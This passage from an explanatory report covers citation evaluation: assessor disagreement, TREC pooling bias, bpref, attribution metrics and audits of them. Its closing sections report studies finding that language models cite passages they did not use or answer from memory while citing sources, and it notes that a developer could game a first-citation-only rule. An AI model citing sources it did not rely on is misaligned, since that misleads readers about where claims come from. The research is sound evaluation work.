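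Real judges do share biases. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied crowd workers, who label documents online for small payments. Their judgments varied with fatigue, the time of day and the day of the week, and showed anchoring, in which an earlier impression pulls a later judgment towards it. If many workers lean the same way, a majority vote won't correct them. Suppose that majority votes of crowd workers call 70 percent of documents relevant, that expert assessors accept 55 percent, and that the two agree on 65 percent, as often as the on-topic judge agreed with the truth. Chance agreement would be 52 percent, so kappa would be only about 0.27. *Mix and Match* (2018) proposes using trusted judges only for the documents that the crowd is likely to label incorrectly.

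The same problem is worse with an LLM judge, because one model often grades every citation in an evaluation. The small models that Yu and colleagues tested were more often too generous than too strict, and there were no overly strict judges to offset their errors.

### Whether the result applies to citations

NIST ran a version of the experiment on a question-answering task, in which systems returned short answers, which are closer to citations than whole documents are. NIST's *Judgment Sets* describes a sample of 100,003 of the 3^198 possible sets of single-judge decisions. According to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, the average tau between the system rankings from pairs of these sets was 0.963. The average was 0.956 when the rankings were compared with one from a reference set in which the judges' disagreements had been settled. So rankings can also stay similar when assessors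 disagree about short texts. But these assessors were matching a text to a question, whereas a support judgment compares a source with a particular claim.

Citations should show the same stability when two systems answer the same large set of questions and the judges' errors don't depend on which system they are reading. The second condition takes more care with citations than with search, because assessors can't reuse one system's support judgments for another. If a lenient assessor reads most of System A's answers and a strict one reads most of System B's, the difference between the assessors will look like a difference between the systems. Most of this risk goes away if the same person judges all the systems' answers to a given question without knowing which system wrote which.

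Absolute rates are not protected in this way, and even random errors distort them. Researchers have reported that 11 percent of claims in Google's AI Overviews are unsupported. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and that a judge gets 10 percent of each kind wrong. The judge will flag 99 of the 110 unsupported claims and 89 of the 890 supported ones, for a reported rate of 188 in 1,000, or about 19 percent. The errors don't cancel because there are about eight times as many supported claims as unsupported ones. A lenient judge who missed half the unsupported claims and never flagged a supported one would report 5.5 percent.

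Evaluators can correct for this if they know the error rates. In the random case, (0.188 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) gives back 0.11. But to learn the error rates, they need a sample of claims with verdicts they trust, and the assessors who supply those verdicts may also disagree.

A verdict on a single citation does not benefit from averaging. In TREC-4, by the estimates for the whole pool, assessor B accepted about 51 percent of the documents that a topic's author had accepted, and assessor C about 62 percent. Although these judgments produced a tau of 0.938, the author's acceptance of a document was therefore not much better than a coin toss at predicting whether a colleague would also find it relevant. Agreement on support may well be higher, and TREC has since measured it for grounded answers.

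The same problem affects a filter that blocks answers when a judge flags one of their claims. Of the 188 claims that the random judge flagged, 89 were supported, so nearly half of what the filter blocked would have been fine. A second judge could help by re-reading the flagged claims. If it also gets 10 percent wrong, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, 98 claims will still be flagged and only about 9 of them will be supported, but 21 unsupported claims will get through instead of 11. If the second judge is another copy of the same model, it will probably repeat most of the first judge's mistakes.

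## Unjudged documents: pooling bias from TREC-8 to citation checks

Nobody reads most of the documents in a large collection. According to figures in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022), the assessors for TREC-8, in 1999, judged about 1,700 of some 525,000 documents per topic. Scorers treat the rest as irrelevant. That is nearly always right for a document picked at random, but one that a good search system ranks near the top may well be relevant even if nobody has judged it.

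### How a pool misses a good document

To build a pool for a topic, the organisers take the top documents (often the top 100) from each participating system's ranked list and merge them, dropping duplicates. An assessor then judges every document in the pool.

In this invented example, the topic is whether Drug X prevents strokes, and the pool takes the top three documents from each of two word-matching systems. System A returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and System B returns documents 2, 4 and 1. The pool therefore holds documents 1 to 4, and the assessor accepts 1 and 2.

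A year later, someone tests System C on the same collection. System C compares meanings instead of words, and returns documents 5, 1 and 6. Document 5 reports a trial of the drug, but A and B missed it because it uses the drug's chemical name and "cerebral infarction" instead of "stroke". Document 5 is relevant and document 6 is not, but nobody has judged either, so the scoring program counts both as irrelevant.

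| System | Precision, as scored | True precision | Recall, as scored | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 67% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |

The three systems are equally good, but C appears half as good as the others. The missing judgment lowers the score of C, which found the document, and raises the scores of A and B, which get perfect recall because the scoring program doesn't count that document as relevant.

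### Zobel's test of fairness

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, looked for both errors in TREC's early collections. He concluded that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, so recall scores were too high. He estimated that judging the top 500 documents instead of the top 100 would roughly double the number of relevant documents found, extrapolating from the rate at which deeper pools turned up more of them. According to NIST's summary of the study, the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics.

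If unjudged relevant documents were spread evenly across systems, the order of the systems would not change. Zobel checked this for each run by deleting from the judgments every relevant document that only that run had contributed, then scoring the run again. The drop in score is roughly what the run would have lost by arriving after the pool had closed.

Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues call this the "leave out uniques" test in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (2007). They report that Zobel found an average change of 0.5 percent for TREC-5 and 2.2 percent for TREC-3. Because a team's runs often resemble each other, NIST later used a stricter version that deletes everything only one team had found. The average change for TREC-8 was still only 0.8 percent. Switching assessors can change scores by as much, so researchers considered these collections *reusable*, meaning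 that they can be used to score new systems fairly. Some of TREC's cross-language collections had larger average changes, of 6 to 8 percent.

A pool can pass the test even if every participant missed the same kind of document. If all the participants search in much the same way, few documents will be unique to one of them, and deleting those few will barely change any score.

### Pools that favour the topic's own words

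In 2005, a run from the company Sabir Research revealed a bias of this kind. TREC had reused 50 old topics with AQUAINT, a new collection of about a million news articles, and pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. Sabir built its queries from documents that assessors had already judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection, rather than from the topics' wording.

Sabir's run scored slightly above the median, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool were relevant and had not been contributed by any other run. Without them, its mean average precision would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of nearly a quarter. Only one other run would have lost more than 8 percent.

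Buckley and colleagues traced the difference to the topics' titles, which are short and resemble search queries. On average, a title word appeared in 72 percent of the documents known to be relevant in AQUAINT, compared with 59 percent in the older collection. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. Among the relevant documents that only Sabir found, the average was 53 percent.

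Their explanation is that search systems sensibly rank documents containing the title words first. A larger collection has more of these documents, and if the pool stays the same size, they eventually fill it. Relevant documents with different wording fall below the cut-off, where nobody judges them.

In TREC's 25-million-page web collections of 2004 and 2005, a title word appeared in about 89 percent of the known relevant pages. The 2005 collection still did fairly well on the leave-out-uniques test, with an average change of 3.9 percent, but most of its runs used the title words to search and so shared the pool's bias. The evidence of bias in both collections is circumstantial because neither included a run like Sabir's that could expose it.

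Buckley and colleagues call the problem "conservative", because it can only underrate a new system that finds different documents. If a paper reports that a new method beat the old TREC runs, that finding is still valid. But some better methods will look no better than the old ones, and nobody will publish them. Their example is a system that searches for concepts instead of particular words.

### Neural systems on old collections

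Neural search programs, which use neural networks to compare meanings, fit that description. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) found that older kinds of pool may be unfair to them. The researchers used the 2019 Deep Learning Track, which had pooled both neural and traditional runs. They built new pools from the top ten results of about half the traditional runs, scored the remaining systems, and compared the rankings with those from the full pool. They then did the same with half the neural runs.

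| Kendall's tau for neural systems, scored by nDCG | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pool from traditional runs | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Pool from neural runs | 0.84 | 0.87 |

When systems were scored by the position of the first relevant result instead, the traditional pools ranked the neural systems no better than chance (tau was −0.12 for documents and 0.004 for passages).

Voorhees and colleagues got a much more reassuring result from TREC-8. They made five new runs, three neural and two based on keywords, and pooled the top 50 documents from these and from 52 runs from 1999 that had never been pooled. TREC assessors read the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found 158, or about 4 percent, relevant. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs with and without the new judgments. Tau between the two rankings was 0.993 for mean average precision.

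The averages hide some large changes on single topics. When one topic with 28 known relevant documents gained four more, a neural run moved up 53 places on that topic. A collection can therefore rank systems almost perfectly overall and still rank one of them unfairly on a particular topic.

The two studies differ mainly in the quality of their pools. TREC-8 pooled the top 100 documents from 71 runs, including several *manual* runs, in which people helped with the search, for example by rewriting queries. Manual runs alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents. Yilmaz and colleagues had only 11 traditional runs for each task, used about half of them at a time, and pooled only the top ten results from each.

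The neural runs on TREC-8 were also fairly weak. Two of the three scored below the plain keyword run, probably because their training data came from a different collection. A stronger system might find more of what the pool missed. Voorhees and colleagues think it unlikely that any system would find enough to change its score much, but they accept that only judging the whole collection could prove it.

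A shallow pool can also be extended. In the Deep Learning Track, once assessors had judged the top ten results, a program trained on their judgments chose more documents that seemed likely to be relevant. When Craswell and colleagues simulated this process with each team left out in turn, most runs kept their usual rank and the rest moved only modestly.

### Measures that skip unjudged documents

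If more judging is too expensive, evaluators can change the measure instead. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, found that the usual measures become unreliable when many judgments are missing, and proposed one that copes better. Their measure, *bpref* (short for binary preference), ignores unjudged documents and penalises a system for ranking judged irrelevant documents above relevant ones. In the version now in common use, each relevant document that the system retrieves earns

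1 − n / min(R, N)

where R is the number of documents judged relevant to the topic, N is the number judged irrelevant, and n is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above this one, counting no more than R of them. Bpref is the sum of these values divided by R.

In the Drug X example, R and N are both 2. System A ranks both relevant documents at the top and scores 1. System B has an irrelevant document between them and scores (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. System C ranks document 1 below only an unjudged document and scores 1/2, or 0.5. By average precision, A scores 1 and C scores 0.25, a gap of 0.75. Bpref narrows the gap to 0.5, but A and C are equally good. The gap remains because bpref removes the penalty for ranking document 5 first but gives no credit for finding it.

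C would also score 0.5 if document 5 were an advertisement for garden furniture. Assessors rejected 96 percent of the newly judged documents in the TREC-8 test, so skipping every unjudged document can inflate the score of a system that returns many irrelevant documents.

Bpref does not correct a biased pool either, because it still relies on the relevant documents in that pool. On the 2004 and 2005 web collections, it ranked systems almost exactly as mean average precision did, which had encouraged the organisers to think pooling was working.

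A third option is to fill in the missing judgments by machine. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues explored ways to build an unbiased set of judgments automatically from a biased one. LLM judges now make it practical to judge every unjudged document directly.

### Judging new documents as they arrive

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, September 2026) describes how a team at the bank JPMorganChase used pooled judgments to choose a search system for answering questions about financial news. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged every document that the first few candidates returned. Whenever the team added another candidate, the model judged only the documents that no earlier candidate had returned. Over four weeks, the team compared 62 configurations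 using 766,350 judgments, which cost about $800. Judging each configuration separately would have taken nearly five times as many judgments.

The researchers also measured how much harm unjudged documents would have done. They ran 11 search systems, grouped into six families, on each of four public datasets. Five families each used a different embedding model, a program that turns text into numbers so that computers can compare meanings. The sixth used plain keyword search. In a leave-one-family-out test, they went through the families one at a time, marked the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant, and checked whether any pairs of systems changed order.

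| Dataset | Pairs in the wrong order | Largest loss of nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0 | 0.008 |

Pool bias therefore caused 19 ranking errors across three datasets and none on Natural Questions, where the families' results overlapped more. Judging new documents on arrival removed all 19, as expected, since judging the deleted documents restores the full set of judgments. The results show that pool bias can still change how modern search systems rank against each other, and that preventing it now takes few resources.

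The results then depend on the judge. Nelson and colleagues compared rankings based on GPT-4.1's judgments with rankings based on published human ones. With nDCG as the metric, the two rankings ordered 89 to 91 percent of pairs the same way for three of the datasets, but only 78 percent for TREC-COVID, where they disagreed on 12 of 55 pairs. TREC-COVID had the lowest agreement and also the most pool bias. The researchers attributed the lower agreement to the gap between a general-purpose model and specialist medical assessors.

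Some of these disagreements may not be model errors. By the researchers' count, about three quarters involved systems that the human judgments couldn't reliably separate either. In the other three datasets, the human judgments also identify only one to three relevant documents per question, so the model may have accepted relevant documents that no person had judged.

The grading scale is a bigger concern for measuring support. GPT-4.1 gave a 1 to documents with "peripheral information" that left the main question unanswered, which is close to TREC's "related" grade. These documents earn credit in nDCG, and they also counted as relevant when the researchers reduced the grades to yes or no. A document that would once have scored zero because nobody had judged it can now earn points for being on topic.

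With the model's judgments, nDCG was on average 51 percent higher on FiQA than with the human ones, and 17 percent higher on Natural Questions. Nelson and colleagues describe the increase as roughly uniform across systems, which would preserve the rankings. But on Natural Questions, it was 46 percent for keyword search and only 2 percent for one embedding system. If part of that gap comes from the model's leniency, judging more documents won't remove it.

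### What citation checks leave unjudged

Citation checks avoid the main problem of old pools because each new answer needs fresh judgments. But checkers still leave some documents unjudged, usually because a rule limits what they read. Pooling studies measured missing judgments of relevance, not of support, so the argument that follows is by analogy, and all its figures are invented.

Some evaluations judge only the first citation after each sentence, as the TREC RAG Track has done. This can lower a system's score on one measure and raise it on another. Suppose an answer has 100 sentences with two citations each. The first citation supports its sentence 60 times and the second 30 times, including 10 times when the first does not. If only first citations are judged, 60% of sentences have support and 60% of citations provide it. If all citations are judged, the figures are 70% and 45%.

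| | First citation only | Both citations |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision (share of citations that support their sentence) | 60% | 45% |
| Citation recall (share of sentences that their citations support) | 60% | 70% |

The rule leaves out 70 bad second citations, which inflates the system's precision. It also gives no credit for the 10 sentences that only the second citation supports, which lowers its recall. A developer who knew the rule could put the best source first and add any number of poor ones after it.

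**Supporting sources that the answer did not cite.** Suppose a model takes the figure for Drug X from the halving trial but cites the review. The checker reads the review and marks the claim unsupported, which is correct for the citation because the figure isn't in the review. But if the evaluator reports that the model made up the claim, the system looks worse than it is because nobody checked the trial. Checking failed claims against everything the model retrieved would separate miscited claims from invented ones. It could also turn up the 15-percent trial, whose omission from the answer makes the system look better than it should.

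Paywalls keep citation checkers from reading some pages, and checkers of Google's AI Overviews could not fetch some social media pages. Suppose that of 100 citations, 60 support their claims, 20 do not, and the checker can't open the other 20. Counting the unread pages as failures, as TREC does with unjudged documents, gives a support rate of 60 percent and lowers the score of any system that cites good journals behind paywalls. Leaving them out, as bpref does, gives 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. This is too high if the unread pages support their claims less often than the rest, and too low if they do so more often. The true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, and an evaluator can report that range.

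**Facts missing from the answer key.** This case is the closest match to pooling bias. The key facts that evaluators look for in an answer may come from a limited set of documents, as they do in the TREC 2025 RAG Track's automatic procedure. A system that finds a correct and useful fact elsewhere gets no credit for it, which hurts its score as the pool hurt System C's. Systems that relied on the same documents as the key score too high, because the key leaves out the facts they missed.

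Evaluators could adapt Zobel's test to measure this last error by removing from the key the facts that came only from one system's documents, then scoring that system again. A large drop in its score would suggest that the key is unfair to new systems. A small drop would be weaker evidence of fairness, because systems that all searched in the same way could have missed the same facts.

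## Automatic attribution metrics: from AIS to the 2026 audits

Paying people to judge whether sources support each new answer is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic metrics. These programs take a claim and its cited source and score how well the source supports the claim. To test a metric, researchers first needed a written standard for the human judgments it should reproduce.

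### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues proposed such a standard in 2021 and named it *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). It asks whether an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the source, the claim holds. The formal definition adds some conditions. The system must point to specific parts of a collection, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia. Assessors read the claim as of a stated time, because the truth of a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the date. The reader has to agree with "a chosen level of confidence", which lets evaluators be stricter about medicine than about pop music.

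Assessors first decide whether they can understand the sentence, given the conversation before it, and only then compare it with the source. This order matters because sentences in an answer often depend on earlier ones. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, the model may reply, "He was 25 years old." The assessor has to judge the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A metric that receives only the reply is checking a different claim, and might count a page about any 25-year-old man as support.

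Some judgments also depend on what the assessor already knows. Rashkin and colleagues list a hard case in which the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the assessor has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

AIS does not check whether a source is reliable, so an answer that matches the anonymous blog post about Drug X would pass, and so would one that matches a forged trial. A high AIS score therefore means only that an answer matches its sources, and an evaluator who reports it as a measure of accuracy is misreading it.

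### Citation recall and precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four AI search engines. Later work adopted their two measures, citation recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their statements).

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
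|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

These products have changed or disappeared since 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show why an evaluation needs to measure both citation precision and citation recall. Nearly two-thirds of YouChat's citations supported their statements, yet about nine in ten of its statements lacked full support. Bing Chat had the best precision by a wide margin but only the third-best recall.

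### ALCE on one sentence with three citations

ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaced the human readers with an *entailment model*, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) calls ALCE's procedure the "de facto standard".

Suppose a model writes, "Drug X halves the risk of stroke in people over 65 and costs $40 a month." It cites a trial that found the drug halved stroke risk, a pharmacy's price list, and a review by specialists that doesn't give the size of the effect.

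ALCE scores recall by joining the three sources into one text and using the entailment model to test whether that text implies the whole sentence. The sentence scores 1 because the trial reports the halving and the price list gives the price.

When ALCE scores precision, a citation fails if it can't support the sentence on its own and the other citations support the sentence without it.

| Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the others support it without this one? | Result |
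|---|---|---|---|
| Halving trial | No | No | Pass |
| Price list | No | No | Pass |
| Review | No | Yes | Fail |

Two of the three citations pass, so precision is 67 percent. ALCE labels the failed citation, the review, "irrelevant" because it adds no support, even though it is about the right drug and discusses stroke. A page on an unrelated subject would get the same label. A developer who reads that a third of the citations are "irrelevant" may well try to fix the search program, although it found a relevant page and the model cited that page for the wrong thing.

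The removal test can also fail a source that supports part of the sentence. Suppose the model cites a second sound trial with the same result instead of the review. Neither trial gives the price, so neither supports the whole sentence alone, and if either is removed, the other still supports the halving. ALCE would count both trials as "irrelevant" and precision would fall to 33 percent, even though removing both would leave the medical claim with no evidence. If the combined sources don't imply the whole sentence, every citation scores zero, including any that support half of it.

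These problems arise because one sentence can contain several claims. Splitting the sentence first would help, but Sarkar and colleagues point out that it is rarely obvious what should count as a single statement or how much context each piece must keep.

Averages over citations have another weakness, because many easy citations can raise a system's precision. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which give the user no new information, but not to the answer, "three months". *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality, and judges each citation using the question, the whole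 answer and everything the model retrieved. This could reveal a better source that the model retrieved but did not cite.

### Partial support

An entailment model that returns only yes or no cannot label a source as partly supporting a claim. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested seven metrics on 12,681 statement-citation pairs from Liu and colleagues' audit. Human assessors had labelled each pair as full, partial or no support, and about 11 percent were partial. One partly supported statement was that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but not the one about location.

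The best metrics separated full support from no support fairly well, but they were least reliable at separating partial support from either. This limits evaluations that give partial support half credit.

Similarity measures did surprisingly well in this study. AutoAIS, a large entailment model, had the highest correlation with the human labels, at 0.604. BARTScore, which Zhang and colleagues class as a similarity measure, was just behind at 0.593. Similarity measures beat the best entailment models at ranking passages to find one that supported a statement.

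The labels don't show which kind of failure the metrics detected, because "no support" covered pages on another subject, pages on the right subject that lacked the fact, and pages that contradicted the statement. A similarity measure could score well by catching only the off-topic pages.

### Eight scorers across several datasets

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, examined whether a metric that works on one dataset can be trusted on another. They compared eight scorers, five of which had no training in judging support:

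- Word overlap divides the number of words that the claim and source share by the number that appear in either.
- MiniLM and MPNet are embedding models, used here to score how close the claim and source are in meaning.
- A fixed blend combines word overlap with MiniLM.
- BERTScore matches the two texts word by word, using embeddings that take account of context.

The other three were trained judges: a general entailment model, an entailment model trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

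The main test was AttributionBench, which collects human judgments of whether cited evidence supports sentences in generated answers. The researchers used 1,610 examples from its four source datasets: AttributedQA (short factual claims), LFQA (long answers), Stanford-GenSearch (from Liu and colleagues' audit) and ExpertQA. They added 2,150 examples from HAGRID, another set of long answers, and 4,000 from VitaminC, a fact-checking set of short, edited claims.

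They scored each metric by *AUROC*, the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect metric gets 1.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| MiniLM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
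| MPNet | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Blend | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| General entailment | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER entailment | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The general entailment model was the best scorer on AttributedQA, where it led BERTScore by 0.213, with a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero. On LFQA it was close to chance and trailed BERTScore by 0.378 (95 percent confidence interval 0.238 to 0.500). Kendall's tau between the two datasets' rankings of scorers was −0.64, which means that 23 of the 28 pairs of scorers changed order.

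Ding and colleagues called a scorer portable if it stayed within the 95 percent confidence interval of the best one on all four AttributionBench datasets, and none did. MiniCheck came closest, falling short of the best scorer by 0.044 on average (interval 0.014 to 0.072). On LFQA, its gap to BERTScore could be due to chance, but on Stanford-GenSearch it trailed by 0.055 (interval 0.010 to 0.104).

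Choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and then using it on the fourth lost 0.172 on average compared with the best choice. Using the general entailment model throughout lost less. The researchers advise checking a metric against human labels from the dataset where it will be used.

The researchers could not establish why the entailment model failed on LFQA. A model designed for short texts may miss support spread over many sentences, and LFQA evidence averages 321 words, compared with 103 for AttributedQA. But doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference. Long answers alone don't explain the failure either, since the model scored best on HAGRID, where the answers are also long but the evidence is short.

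An LLM judge was more consistent across datasets. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to rate from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supported each claim, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four AttributionBench datasets and did much better than any other scorer on ExpertQA. But it cost about 100 times as much, and 15 percent of its replies contained no usable score. In a separate test on 160 examples, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Two models may share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

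### What a similarity measure can pass

The trained judges had a clear advantage on only two of the six datasets, AttributedQA and VitaminC. On Stanford-GenSearch, word overlap scored 0.82, as high as any trained judge, even though it cannot distinguish "halves the risk" from "doubles the risk" if the source contains both verbs. On ExpertQA, an embedding model was the best of the eight metrics, though all of them were weak. On HAGRID, BERTScore was within 0.01 of the top score.

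A metric can score well without detecting support if many of the unsupported claims cite off-topic pages. Consider an imaginary scorer that measures only topic. It always ranks an on-topic citation above an off-topic one, and ranks on-topic citations against each other at random. Suppose that every supported claim cites an on-topic page, and that 70 of 100 unsupported claims cite off-topic pages. The scorer's AUROC is then

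0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85

which equals MiniCheck's score on LFQA. If only 30 of the 100 failures are off topic, it drops to 0.65. In the earlier 100-citation example, where 35 of the 40 failures were on topic, it would be just 0.56.

If a similarity measure can pass a test, passing it does not show that another metric detects support. MiniCheck's score of 0.78 on Stanford-GenSearch therefore can't prove that it does more than match topics there, though it may well do so. Two metrics can also get the same score by catching different failures.

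VitaminC is a harder test for similarity because it pairs each claim with nearly identical versions of the evidence, only some of which support it. The five scorers not trained to judge support fell to between 0.60 and 0.63, while the trained judges scored 0.81 or more. This is the best evidence in the audit that trained judges detect something beyond topic. But VitaminC is only one dataset, and Ding and colleagues caution that its short fact-checking claims differ from generated answers in other ways too.

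The audit also included a test closer to relevance. For each sentence taken from a reference answer, the researchers mixed the passages behind that answer with five others that shared many of the sentence's words. A scorer succeeded if it ranked one of the answer's own passages first. MPNet succeeded 93 percent of the time, word overlap 78 percent and an entailment model 59 percent. An evaluator who used this test to choose a metric for support would pick MPNet, which scored only 0.61 on VitaminC.

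When a test covers answers written from search results, most of its unsupported examples should cite on-topic sources, because the search will already have filtered out most off-topic ones. A simple way to check a test set is to run word overlap on it first, and if that scores 0.82, the set needs harder unsupported examples.

### Whether the model used the source

A metric that compares a claim with a source cannot show how the model produced the claim. The model may have answered from what it memorised in training and then cited a passage that happened to support the claim. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. They define a citation as *faithful* if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the claim, and causally influenced what the model wrote.

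The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. After the model answered, they copied a short phrase from a cited statement into a document that the model had not cited for it, then asked the question again. For example, the model had said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a page about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that page for the actor's name.

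| Where the phrase was added | Answers that repeated the phrase | Cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A document from an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. That overstates the result, because 57 percent is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The percentages also exclude about a third of the cases, in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase. Counting those as cases where the plant failed lowers the 57 percent to 39 percent.

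Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a control, they subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same document for the claim without the planted words. For a retrieved document that the model had not originally cited, this rate is zero by design, because the model receives the original input and gives its original answer.

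They planted four words each time and counted every case. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

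The control made a large difference when the model already cited the altered passage for another sentence. The model had cited all of these passages before anyone altered them, and it cited 79 to 90 percent of them afterward, counting citations for any sentence. The planted words therefore slightly reduced a citation rate that would look alarming without the control.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in planting. The altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. In one case, they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon about the Joker. The model then cited the summary for the claim that Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The summary doesn't support that claim, but with the added words it looks closer to doing so than a Nixon speech with a stray name in it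 would. This may partly explain why relevant documents attracted so many more citations than unrelated ones in the Command R+ test.

Abbas and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the facts in the passages. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the model the same question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory.

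| Model | Answered from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% |

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. When the researchers first ran it, they left the original number in passage titles, which roughly doubled the rate for some models. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6 percent when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off. It is sensible for a model not to repeat an absurd date, so 4.6 percent is probably the better estimate of ordinary reliance on memory. All the models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the upward trend with model size continues to the largest ones.

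The four larger models in the table cited sources for 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages, so a reader could not have told the two kinds of claim apart by whether they had a citation.

Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models could not distinguish the two kinds of claim. AUROC was 0.53 on the 7-billion-parameter model's answers when the entailment model was given only the cited passage. They say this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use but not this experiment. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so claims from memory no longer had support, and a good support metric should have detected this. For example, one answer said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited passages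 that now said 1866. On average, the entailment model scored such claims higher than claims that matched their passages. The metric failed to detect missing support because it accepted passages on the right subject with the wrong date.

Some evidence suggests that models choose citations by a similar shortcut. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts made a citation appear. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study covered one small model answering simple questions from a single document, and the researchers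 did not trace how it produced the answers. But if the result holds more widely, it would help explain why models cite pages that are on topic but don't support the claim.

### What a reader needs from a citation

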